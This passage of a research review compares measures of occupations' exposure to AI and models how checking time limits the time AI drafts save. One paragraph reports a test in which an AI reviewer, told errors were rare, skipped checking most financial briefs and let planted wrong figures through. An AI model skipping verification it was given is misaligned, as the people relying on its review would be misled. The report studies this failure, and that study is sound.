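| Sales | 0.462 | 0.22–0.61 | Language models: telemarketers first |
| Life, physical and social science | 0.461 | 0.36–0.55 | GAISI: conservation professionals third; patents: among the highest |
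| Education | 0.433 | 0.21–0.47 | Language models: university teachers take 14 of the top 20 places; patents: among the lowest |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.341 | 0.14–0.41 | Patents: near the bottom |
| Construction | 0.069 | 0.09–0.21 | GAISI: construction labourers second from last |

Technical work leads on the 2023 rubric and in GAISI, if "technical" means computing. Clerical work leads in the ILO and OECD measures. Scientific work is at the top only in GAISI and the patent ranking, and in the middle on the rubric. Creative work as a whole leads in none of these measures. Interior designers rank first for image generation, and writers and translators are near the top of the rubric's list, but their group also includes people whose work has little exposure to AI.

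The patent ranking deserves the least weight here. Webb's study predates ChatGPT, so the ranking is poor evidence about text generators, despite the title of EY's article. The ranking places plant operators and agricultural workers in the top ten and administrative assistants in the bottom ten.

### Computing and mathematics

Code accounts for most of this group's lead. The rubric counts writing code as direct exposure, and scores are highest where coding makes up most of the job: 0.941 for computer programmers, 0.931 for web developers and 0.868 for software developers. Jobs that focus more on people, equipment and organisation score lower, at 0.594 for user support specialists and 0.571 for IT project managers. Computer and information research scientists score only 0.600, even though the rubric's example of a directly exposed scientific task came from that occupation.

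The ILO scores are lower and closer together, at 0.57 for applications programmers, 0.53 for software developers and 0.49 for systems analysts, who spend much of their time finding out what an organisation needs. That puts developers below bank tellers (0.58). But Gmyrek and colleagues describe their scores as a snapshot of early 2025. Frank and colleagues cite measurements showing that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024, so software work would probably score considerably higher if the ILO repeated its exercise today.

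The ILO index groups mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians in one category, which scores 0.56. GPT-4's ratings on the rubric vary widely within that group, with mathematicians rated highest of all occupations, statisticians at 0.789 and actuaries at 0.500.

### Architecture and engineering

Engineers write specifications, run calculations and prepare reports, all of which a language model can help with. They also inspect sites, test prototypes and are responsible for the safety of their designs. The mix of these tasks differs between branches. On the rubric, computer hardware engineers score 0.694 and automotive engineers 0.660, against 0.446 for mechanical and 0.441 for civil engineers. Technicians who mostly handle equipment score lower, down to 0.217 for photonics technicians.

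In the ILO index, civil, mechanical and electrical engineers score 0.30 to 0.32 and count as "not exposed", as plumbers do. Among engineers, only those in telecommunications and electronics reach an exposure gradient. The "not exposed" label is too strong for work that includes so much calculation and documentation. It results partly from the ILO's focus on automation, since a tool that saves an engineer hours may still be far from automating the task.

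Drawing is the other big part of the work, and ratings of it vary most. It accounts for this sector's first place in the 2023 image ranking. Electrical drafters score 0.583 on the rubric and mechanical drafters 0.500, but the ILO gives draughtspersons only 0.35. An image generator can quickly make a convincing picture of a building, but the picture doesn't supply the exact dimensions a builder needs.

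### Life, physical and social science

Scientists who work mainly with data and text score high. Bioinformatics scientists are at 0.725 on the rubric, physicists at 0.700 and survey researchers at 0.625. Those who collect samples or run laboratory equipment score much lower, with microbiologists and zoologists at 0.393, chemists at 0.385, food scientists at 0.346 and nuclear technicians at 0.167. In the ILO index, economists (0.55) and meteorologists (0.54) score well above biologists (0.40), chemists (0.39) and geologists (0.36). The two measures disagree mainly on physicists, who score only 0.38 in the ILO index.

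The group's rubric average also depends on how much weight tool-dependent tasks get. Biologists, medical scientists, economists and historians are among more than sixty occupations that score exactly 0.500. GPT-4 probably marked every task in most of these jobs as tool-dependent, because the only other way to score 0.500 is to have equal numbers of E1 and E0 tasks. If so, GPT-4 rated AI as able to help with nearly everything these scientists do, once the right software exists.

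Human raters sometimes gave higher exposure scores than GPT-4 did. They put animal scientists, another occupation that GPT-4 rated at 0.500, in their top five. Averages based on the human ratings could therefore place science higher or lower than ninth.

### Arts, design and media

No group has a wider range of scores. Writing and translation jobs score high, with interpreters and translators at 0.882, authors and poets at 0.875, technical writers at 0.700 and journalists at 0.650. Court reporters, whom the US classification counts as media workers, have the group's highest score. Performers and athletes lower the average, with actors at 0.184, dancers at 0.036 and athletes at zero.

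Visual work scores in between. Graphic designers, interior designers, art directors and film editors all score exactly 0.500, as expected under a rubric that always treats making images as tool-dependent. Photographers (0.397) and fashion designers (0.400) score lower, since much of their work involves cameras, fabric and people.

The ILO index also gives text occupations high scores, with translators at 0.59, authors at 0.55 and journalists at 0.54, and it puts graphic designers in Gradient 2 at 0.49. But visual artists score 0.21, the same as air-conditioning mechanics, which is hard to reconcile with the ILO's own explanation that models can now produce images and video. The score is probably low because the category covers people who paint and sculpt by hand. The ILO similarly groups composers with musicians and singers, at 0.28, although a composer who works at a computer and a violinist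 in an orchestra clearly differ in their exposure to the technology. Music directors and composers score 0.700 on the rubric.

### Legal work

Lawyers score 0.432 on the rubric, below accountants and well below secretaries. Legal research, drafting contracts and summarising case files suit a language model, but lawyers also advise clients, negotiate, appear in court and must take responsibility for their advice. Jobs with more searching and paperwork score higher, with paralegals at 0.500 and people who search property titles at 0.559. In the ILO index, lawyers score 0.36 and judges 0.31.

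Legal services ranked first among industries for exposure to language models in 2023, partly because the method gives higher scores to work that relies on abilities such as written comprehension, which lawyers need in everything they do. Law firms also employ workers from the office group, which raises the industry's exposure. Legal secretaries, for example, score 0.679 on the rubric and 0.55 in the ILO index, far above lawyers.

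### Business, finance and office work

Financial work consists largely of reading figures, checking them against rules and writing up the result. On the rubric, tax preparers score 0.625, loan officers 0.583 and accountants 0.550. Jobs that depend on advice or negotiation, such as management analyst (0.409), tend to score lower. Financial analysts score 0.462 on the rubric but 0.62 in the ILO index, which puts them in its highest gradient.

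Loan officers are in the ILO's top exposure gradient, with a score of 0.60, but Gmyrek and colleagues think banks may be reluctant to let AI decide on mortgages because they want human judgement and accountability.

Office work ranks second, behind computing. Its most exposed tasks involve moving information from one form to another. Payroll clerks score 0.841 on the rubric, data entry keyers and insurance claims clerks 0.833, and bookkeeping clerks 0.783. The group's average is lower because it also includes people who carry or sort things, such as mail carriers (0.250) and postal sorters (0.118), and people who deal with visitors, such as receptionists (0.526). Without the postal workers, office work would score closer to computing.

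### Education, health and sales

Teachers' scores rise with the age of their students. On the rubric, kindergarten teachers score 0.230, primary teachers 0.303, secondary teachers 0.328 and university teachers of English 0.545. Preparing materials and marking written work are similar at every level, but kindergarten teachers spend most of the day with small children. The indices differ sharply on university teachers, who fill most of the top 20 places for language models in the 2023 ranking but are among the ten lowest groups in the patent ranking. The ILO gives them 0.37 and rates their exposure as minimal.

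In health care, records and documentation drive exposure, and physical contact limits it. Health information technologists score 0.656 on the rubric and medical records specialists 0.618, while registered nurses score 0.333, dentists 0.250 and surgical assistants 0.036. Radiologists, who work mainly with images and reports, score 0.483. The ILO scores general practitioners at 0.29 and dentists at 0.15. Some of the sector's most exposed staff, including medical secretaries at 0.688, are again in other occupation groups.

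Exposure in sales work depends on whether the seller and customer meet in person. Telemarketers score 0.792 on the rubric and insurance agents 0.579, compared with 0.375 for shop salespeople and 0.241 for cashiers. The ILO index has the same split, with 0.61 for call-centre salespeople and 0.38 for shop assistants.

### Manual and care work

Nearly every measure of exposure to language models ranks manual work last. Construction averages 0.069 on the rubric, the ILO gives bricklayers 0.09, and packers and bottlers have the lowest GAISI score, 0.115. The few tasks that raise these scores involve records, schedules and orders. Exceptions are usually people who write instructions for machines. Programmers of computer-controlled machine tools, for example, score 0.781, while the production group they belong to averages 0.128.

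Healthcare support occupations average 0.239 on the exposure rubric, but that figure includes medical transcriptionists at 0.867. Home health aides, who wash, dress and feed people, score 0.067.

These scores measure exposure to software that handles text and images. *The OECD AI exposure measure* also covers robotics and machine vision, and finds some occupations more exposed to those than to language systems. A warehouse worker with a score near zero on the rubric could still lose tasks to a robot.

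## How measurement choices change the ranking

GPT-4 produced most of the rubric scores compared so far, using rules written for the chatbots of early 2023. Researchers have since given the same rules to other models, rewritten the rules, varied the weight of tool-dependent tasks and made more complete task lists. Some of these changes barely affect the ranking of occupations, but others move whole fields up or down, and the rank of scientific work is among those that change most.

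### The same rubric with newer models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical task descriptions to GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 with Gemini to 0.51 with Claude, and one pair of models agreed on only 57% of task labels. Agreement looks weaker after allowing for chance. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 for Gemini and Claude, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

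The gaps for single occupations can be much wider. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists are 10% exposed in GPT-4's original ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's. Claude also gave high scores to people who manage others, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, while Gemini scored the same jobs very low. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's own university, Northwestern, lists accountants and advertising managers as further examples of these gaps.

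The 10% for economists must refer to direct exposure (alpha), because GPT-4's beta score for them is 0.500. If 10% of their tasks are E1, a beta of 0.5 requires 80% to be E2, which leaves 10% at E0. GPT-4 therefore judged that AI could speed up 90% of an economist's tasks, but that a chatbot alone could speed up only 10%. The newer models may have moved many tasks from "needs more software" to "a chatbot is enough", which is reasonable given how much chatbots have improved since 2023. Direct exposure was also the label on which GPT-4 and the human raters agreed least.

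People have already misreported these figures. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Her university describes that range as the share of exposed tasks in the average job, which fits the paper's phrase "mean exposure", and gives 3% to 51% as the share of high-risk occupations.

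The choice of model also affects research that uses the scores. Yin and colleagues compared employment changes in more and less exposed places and jobs. Their estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had rated the tasks. Across counties, the estimate went from a statistically significant negative to an insignificant positive, depending on the model. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect, so a researcher who had used only one model would have reported either a job loss or no significant effect.

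The Financial Times notes that GPT-4's ratings match measured use of AI best, even though newer models have presumably learned more about what AI can do. This match may be weak evidence, because some measures of use depend on the 2023 ratings. Anthropic's, for example, counts a task only if those ratings already treated it as feasible. Yin and her co-authors recommend reporting results from several models, but they also object more basically to using a language model to measure the reach of language models.

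### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Mouchel and colleagues changed both the raters and the rubric. They had seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from six developers rate 18,796 task-occupation pairs, using a rubric for the AI agents of 2026. Under this rubric, the AI system can browse the web, fill in forms, and work in office software and e-mail with the worker's own login. A task counts as tool-dependent only if it needs something beyond that, such as a custom link to a company's internal database.

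The models also had to split every task into two to five subtasks and label the whole task according to the subtasks that take most of the time. A quick report at the end of a long site inspection could therefore no longer make the whole inspection count as exposed. In the main version of the index, the models received recent news and research passages about AI, along with O\*NET data on working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion.

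Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. But all seven put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the tool-dependent class, where exposure depends on software that has yet to be built, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4. The half weight that beta gives this class is a choice, and Mouchel and colleagues recalculated everything with weights from 0 to 1.

The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. One of the two 2026 versions averages the seven models equally. The other, the calibrated version, uses weights that the researchers chose to fit data on how people use Claude. The last column compares the calibrated version's ranking of occupations with the ranking from GPT-4's ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

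| Weight on tool-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 index, equal average | 2026 index, calibrated | Rank correlation, calibrated and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 | 0.92 |

Raising the weight on tool-dependent tasks increases the number of highly exposed workers in the 2023 ratings from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% of workers to 57%, even though no task's label changes. An occupation whose tasks are all tool-dependent has a score equal to the weight, so it crosses the 0.5 threshold when the weight does. The calibrated version of the 2026 index gives a higher count of exposed workers than the 2023 index at weights up to 0.25 and a lower count at weights of 0.5 and above.

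As Mouchel and colleagues argue, data can't settle how much weight to give tool-dependent exposure. But *Nine Raters, One Index*, the revised version of Henseke and colleagues' British index, estimates which weight best fits workers' own reports of using AI. For eight of its nine rating models, tool-dependent exposure predicted use less strongly than direct exposure did, with an average implied weight of about a third. The estimates were imprecise, and for six of the nine models they were compatible with the usual 0.5. A weight of 0.5 may therefore be slightly too high for describing current use, but these estimates don't show how much weight a planner should give to software that may arrive in five years.

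### Which jobs rise and fall under the 2026 rules

At the usual half weight, the calibrated index is lower than the 2023 scores for 20 of the 22 occupation groups. The exceptions are legal work, which rises from 0.49 to 0.60, and business and financial operations, from 0.52 to 0.55. The biggest falls are in healthcare practice, office and administrative support, and protective services such as policing.

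| Occupation | 2023 score | 2026 score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Most of this pattern reflects whether a task involves working with documents or being there in person. Preparing legal briefs, reading the papers in a court case and building economic forecasts moved up from tool-dependent to direct exposure. Presenting a case to a jury, negotiating a pay agreement and checking a building site moved down to no exposure. GPT-4 had rated such in-person tasks as ones that some future tool would help with. The newer models had to identify what takes up the time in a task, and for these tasks their answer was mostly being there in person. The result for court reporters is still surprising, since much of their job is turning speech into text.

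Of the 1,288 tasks in the calibration data for which people demonstrably use Claude, the calibrated version of the 2026 index rates 23.6% as not exposed, including critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories. Mouchel and colleagues correctly note that people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes, but they also call these zero ratings the least reliable part of the index. They used small models, which may underestimate what larger systems can do, and no outside experts checked the labels.

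Calibration also gives half the weight to the most conservative model, Alibaba's Qwen3, and tilts the index towards well-paid desk jobs like those of Claude's typical users. Under the 2023 scores, the best-paid fifth of workers were 2.8 times as exposed as the worst-paid fifth. The ratio is 3.9 when the models are weighted equally and 4.9 after calibration. Mouchel and colleagues recommend equal weighting for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

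### Tasks missing from the list

GPT-4 and the models that Yin's and Mouchel's teams used all rated O\*NET's task descriptions, so none of them could score a task that O\*NET leaves out. Researchers on TaskNet, a Stanford project published in November 2026, interviewed 132 workers in six occupations to find out how much is missing. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the method. The researchers turned 2,726 descriptions of everyday tasks into 202 standard statements, which O\*NET's own analysts accepted. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated how relevant and important each statement was.

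Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. When the researchers checked both lists against interviews they had held back, TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks workers reported and O\*NET covered 79%. O\*NET therefore captures most of what people say they do, at least in these six occupations. Exposure estimates based on the new list rose for some work and fell for other work, so the gaps in O\*NET don't bias the scores in one obvious direction.

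A longer list would still treat everyone in an occupation alike. To avoid this, Ledingham and colleagues took tasks from 283,484 job advertisements for the British civil service and had eight models estimate how much of each task AI could perform. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together explained 4.0%. Two officials with the same grade and profession can evidently have quite different exposure, which an occupational average can't show.

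Lund and colleagues, in a paper from Cohere's research lab, argue more broadly against relying on the 2023 scores. The scores cover a single period, but AI has since improved and O\*NET has added and dropped tasks. They also cover only the United States, so a Danish study that used them had to restrict itself to occupations with a clear match in the American classification. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people, often in poorer countries, who prepare training material for AI systems.

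Lund and colleagues' most important objection is to the task approach itself. They argue that supervising people depends on judgement and relationships that a list of separate tasks leaves out, and that the scores are least reliable where policymakers need them most. Results differ most between models for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, and are stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work. This pattern fits their explanation, but it could also arise because raters find it hard to decide whether half of a mixed job's time is physical.

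### Do the scores measure AI or desk work?

Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that two of the most cited exposure scores are largely measures of how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, an index of cognitive abilities correlates at 0.70 with GPT-4's 2023 scores and at 0.85 with the measure that Felten, Raj and Seamans built from human abilities in 2021. The correlations with manual abilities are −0.83 and −0.91. Webb's patent-based measure has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive abilities and almost none with the other two measures.

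Exposure scores should overlap somewhat with cognitive content, because language models do cognitive work. A measure that gave bricklayers and translators the same score would be a bad measure of exposure to them. But the overlap matters when researchers use the scores to explain outcomes such as pay or hiring. Like earlier researchers, Rai found that more exposed occupations are better paid, but the relationship reversed once cognitive content was held constant. A study that attributes a change in desk workers' pay or hiring to AI exposure may therefore be picking up the effect of something else that happened to desk workers at the same time.

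Another comparison suggests that much of the agreement between measures depends on the divide between desk work and manual work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how easily a developer could train an AI system to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries repeatedly and gets a reward for good results. Tasks score high if a computer can simulate them and someone can check the result. Tasks that need a physical body score zero, and 43.9% of all tasks scored zero.

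Across all tasks, the resulting occupation scores have a correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's beta. Among only the tasks that don't need a body, the correlation falls to 0.379, and the correlation with the human version of beta is slightly negative (−0.102). The two measures capture different things, so a low correlation doesn't show that either is wrong. But two indices can correlate strongly across the whole economy because both give jobs like dishwashing a zero, and still rank different office jobs at the top.

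### How stable the rankings are

Defenders of exposure scores can argue that measurement choices mostly affect the level of exposure, while researchers mainly need the ranking of occupations. In the most thorough test of this, Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of work activity and occupation group. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, but the rank correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.92. Raising the threshold for exposure from a 25% to a 50% time saving cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but the two rankings of workers still had a correlation of 0.91.

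They also measured which changes affect the ranking most. Each figure below is a reliability score, where 1 means the change leaves the ranking the same.

| What changes | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance, repeated runs of one model | 0.89–0.96 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.845 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 |

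Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model, so a researcher who updates an old index with the same company's latest model shouldn't expect to reproduce it. Averaging all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports similar results on jobs and AI across five quite different measures of exposure (EIG 2025). Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who also used three models, found correlations of at least 0.965 between their occupation rankings, though the many physical tasks that scored zero probably raised those correlations.

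This is a good defence of the broad order, but Yin's university says that the rankings in her study barely correlate with one another. A difference in what the models were asked may explain much of the conflict. Henseke and colleagues' models gave probabilities for the labels, with half weight for tool-dependent tasks. When one model had to choose a single label under the original rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with those it gave as probabilities. That is close to the 0.54 in the weight table for direct exposure alone. Rankings seem to be fairly stable only when tool-dependent tasks get some weight.

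Agreement between the nine models doesn't prove that they are right. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably include much of the public discussion about which jobs AI will affect. If all nine repeat the same mistake, averaging their answers won't remove it.

### Creative, technical and scientific work under the different choices

Computing's high rank depends least on the choice of measure. It comes first among the occupation groups on the 2023 rubric, and also in the reinforcement learning index with each of its three rating models. Writing code counts as direct exposure, so computing's score doesn't depend on credit for future software. In the revised British index, information technology professionals rank second of 78 occupations, and they rank no lower than twelfth with any model. The main exception is the ILO's index, which places software developers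 behind several clerical jobs. Engineers' rank depends more on the measure, since many of them score high on the 2023 rubric but low for reinforcement learning.

Measurement choices affect creative occupations differently depending on what people produce. Writers score high even when tool-dependent tasks get zero weight, because writing is directly exposed. In the British index, media professionals rank third when the nine models' ratings are averaged, a place conservation professionals held when one Gemini model did the rating. Individual models rank media professionals anywhere from first to fifteenth. Writers rank lower on measures that favour tasks with checkable results. With physical tasks excluded, writers, authors and editors are above the median for exposure on the 2023 scores but below it for reinforcement learning. Visual designers' scores depend much more on the weight given to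 tool-dependent tasks, because the 2023 rubric puts image-making in that category. Someone who only made images would score 0, 0.5 or 1 as that weight rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

Scientific work is the most sensitive of the three to measurement choices. Under GPT-4's ratings, economists score 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at the same three weights, which would put them near the bottom, in the middle or near the top. Biologists and medical scientists also have a beta of 0.500, so their position is likely to move similarly. Physicists, biochemists and medical scientists, like the writers, score high for exposure and low for reinforcement learning, even when only their desk tasks count. Research and development managers rank first in the British index, and no model puts them below eleventh, but that result comes from the answers of 18 people.

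## Why tasks that begin with a draft score high

Writing and coding stay near the top of most exposure rankings, while the positions of visual design and science vary more with the measure used. The usual explanation is that a model can produce a usable first draft, which a person then checks and refines. This works well for writing and code but less well for engineering and science, because the time saved depends on how long the checking takes and on what else the job involves.

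### What the work has in common

A report, a logo, a program, a data analysis and a mathematical proof share features that suit generative AI. Each consists of text, images or symbols, which a model can produce directly. Developers can train models on huge numbers of earlier examples. Making a version by hand takes hours or days, and judging a finished one often takes much less time.

Some drafts are much easier to check than others. An art director can reject a logo at a glance, and a programmer can run a function against a set of tests in seconds. A sales chart may look right even though the program behind it combined two tables wrongly, and finding the mistake means going back to the data. Checking a legal memo takes much longer than reading it, because a lawyer has to open every case it cites. Checking a claim about a new drug may mean running an experiment, which takes far longer than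 writing the claim.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because users could check the output in seconds. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling with the price of computing, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The early pattern fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since chatbots and image generators were also cheap and easy to try.

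### A model of the time saved

The 2023 rubric counts a task as exposed if AI halves its time at equal quality. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much this depends on checking. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand, and prompting the system and checking its draft together take c hours. The draft is usable with probability q. Otherwise the worker throws it away and does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is

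c + (1 − q)H

which is no more than H/2 when

q ≥ 1/2 + c/H

If a task takes four hours and prompting and checking take 0.6 hours, AI halves the time once 65% of drafts are usable. If prompting and checking take 1.6 hours, 90% of drafts must be usable. A rater who considers only draft quality would score both cases the same, but slow checking can keep a task below the threshold even when most drafts are good.

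It is harsh to assume that people throw away every failed draft, because they often repair them. If a repair takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the condition becomes q ≥ 2c/H.

| Prompting and checking, for a 4-hour task | Usable drafts needed if failures are redone by hand | Usable drafts needed if repairs take half the manual time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hours | 55% | 10% |
| 0.6 hours | 65% | 30% |
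| 1.6 hours | 90% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 100% |

Drafts that are easy to fix save the most time when they are also quick to check. If checking a draft takes half as long as doing the task by hand, only a model whose drafts need no fixes could halve the total time. If checking takes longer than that, no model could.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional assignments, applies the same model to measured times. Experts took 404 minutes per assignment on average, by their own estimates, and graders took 109 minutes to review an AI's version. c/H is therefore about 0.27, and roughly 77% of drafts would have to be usable. Experts preferred the work of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to a human expert's in 39% of cases. If that is the share of usable drafts, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times as fast, or 1.39 times if the expert kept asking for new drafts until one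 was good enough.

Preferring the model's version is a strict test of usability, since many of the losing drafts were acceptable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore calculates a range for the speed-up, from 1.12 if every failed draft needed a complete redo to 3.56 if none took any time to fix. The rubric's threshold is a speed-up of 2, so the same assignments could count as exposed or not depending on how long the failed drafts take to fix. OpenAI had advertised a speed-up of about 100 times, which counts only the model's running time.

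### How much checking is enough

The model treats c as fixed, but workers decide how carefully to check. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it as it is and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst appears more productive, but that brief still contains the wrong figures. A rater who applies the equal-quality condition should count only the first analyst's saving.

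Lijo also derives how long a worker should check. Suppose a fraction e of drafts contain an error, finding one takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and an error that slips through costs C minutes later. Checking pays only if e is above

e\* = κ/(C − R)

and the best checking time is then

V = κ ln(e/e\*)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and C = 600, e\* is about 0.85%. A worker should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and for less than one minute if 1% do.

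Better models therefore reduce checking, but slowly. In this example, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen to that point, below 0.85%, a firm would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The formulas assume at most one important error per draft and a particular search pattern, so the exact minutes matter less than the slow decline.

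### What people do after the draft

Someone has to supply the context that a request leaves out. When the *GDPval* researchers cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. Systems that can search a firm's files and e-mail should need less of this help, but they can't find context that nobody wrote down, such as what a client said over lunch. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sort tasks by the knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is and how much they depend on other tasks. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so experiments may understate the problem.

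Taste is harder to delegate, partly because people often discover what they want by looking at versions. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes that in exploratory work the person forms the goal along the way and so must stay involved. Liang's model splits human effort into specifying, dividing up, checking and correcting the work, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better systems reduce the effort per unit of work, but a job twice as large still takes about twice the effort. Liang concedes that this proportionality comes from the assumptions. It would not hold if systems learned what the person wants during the task.

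People's checking work can shrink most where machines can do the checking. Liang expects code with tests and mathematics with formal proofs to be automated quickly, and design, writing and strategy to resist automation. People still have to make sure that the tests cover what users need, or that the theorem in the proof checker is the one they meant. Without automatic checks, faster drafting may only lengthen the queue for review. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes this in software companies and predicts that they will automate low-risk checks and have people focus on risky changes.

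A second AI system can also check the draft, with mixed results. Lijo had one model review 40 short financial briefs drafted by another, with a wrong figure planted in 30% of them. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked the briefs and let no errors through. When told that only 3% of briefs had errors, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so it missed errors only when it didn't check the figures. The test covered only one reviewing model and one kind of document. Catalini and colleagues also warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI systems they check.

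Better drafts don't reduce responsibility for the result. A structural engineer who signs a calculation is liable for it, whoever did the arithmetic. Better drafts make mistakes rarer, but shifting the liability takes a change in the law, a contract or insurance. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to start selling such insurance. Rare mistakes can still do great damage, and *GDPval*'s speed estimates don't account for them. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic, a category for errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

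Liang's model covers only mental effort, so it leaves out the time spent on laboratory experiments, clinical trials, hardware and interviews with users. A better language model may reduce the number of experiments a scientist needs, but it can't make cells grow faster. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, similarly finds that when verifying a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates people can verify.

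The work left over may also be harder than average. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't reveal how much work the remaining cases take. If AI handles 90% of a design office's requests, but the other 10% used to take 40% of the hours, it saves at most 60% of the time. Many people also learned to handle the hard cases by doing the easy ones. Catalini and colleagues fear that automating junior work will leave fewer people able to check it later. *Workflows and Automation* similarly finds, in theory, that automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest.

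### One check for several tasks

Exposure scores rate tasks separately, as if a person checked the output of each. Demirer, Horton and colleagues show why this can mislead in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). A data scientist might ask an AI system to fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check only the report. Adding a task to the chain lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, but the person still checks only once.

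In one example, a task takes 8 minutes by hand, and each AI attempt takes 6 minutes to prompt and check and succeeds 70% of the time. Retrying until it works takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average, so doing it by hand is faster. Two such tasks in a row take 16 minutes by hand, but having AI do both in a single attempt, and retrying until both succeed, takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes on average. If a task that AI does badly comes between them, combining them this way no longer saves time, even though the number of exposed tasks is the same.

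Demirer and colleagues combined human exposure ratings with records of Claude use and found, as they expected, that AI-executed tasks sit next to each other more often than chance would produce. They also found that AI does fewer of the exposed tasks when those tasks are scattered through a workflow. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to supply it for occupations, but the results also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. They assume that checking the final output takes the same effort however long the chain of AI tasks is. This seems optimistic, because a data scientist who hasn't seen the analysis may need much longer to check the report.

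### When one weak task limits the rest

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task reduces the value of the rest. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The aleximas newsletter post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains that, in the model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours between the tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time spent on it.

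Suppose a designer spends two hours each on agreeing the brief, developing a concept, making layouts and preparing files, and that two hours give a quality of 1. If output is the product of the four qualities, it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the layouts and files at a quality of 0.8 each, the designer can spend four hours on each of the other two tasks, doubling their quality, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56. The designer is then worth more despite doing fewer tasks. But if the AI layouts have a quality of only 0.1, output falls to 0.32. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up task scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

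The argument fits a designer who deals with clients, since extra time on the brief can improve everything that follows. A designer who only resizes advertisements has few other tasks to move to, and the post argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate jobs like that, because automating the last task saves the whole salary. For an engineer, the limit is often safety. A wrong load calculation makes good drawings worthless, so the draft has to be nearly as reliable as the engineer's own work before the time it frees is useful. The argument fits scientists least well. The model assumes that twice the time gives twice the quality, but a biologist who finishes a paper early can't double the quality of an assay by watching it for longer.

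### Whether the remaining work needs more expertise

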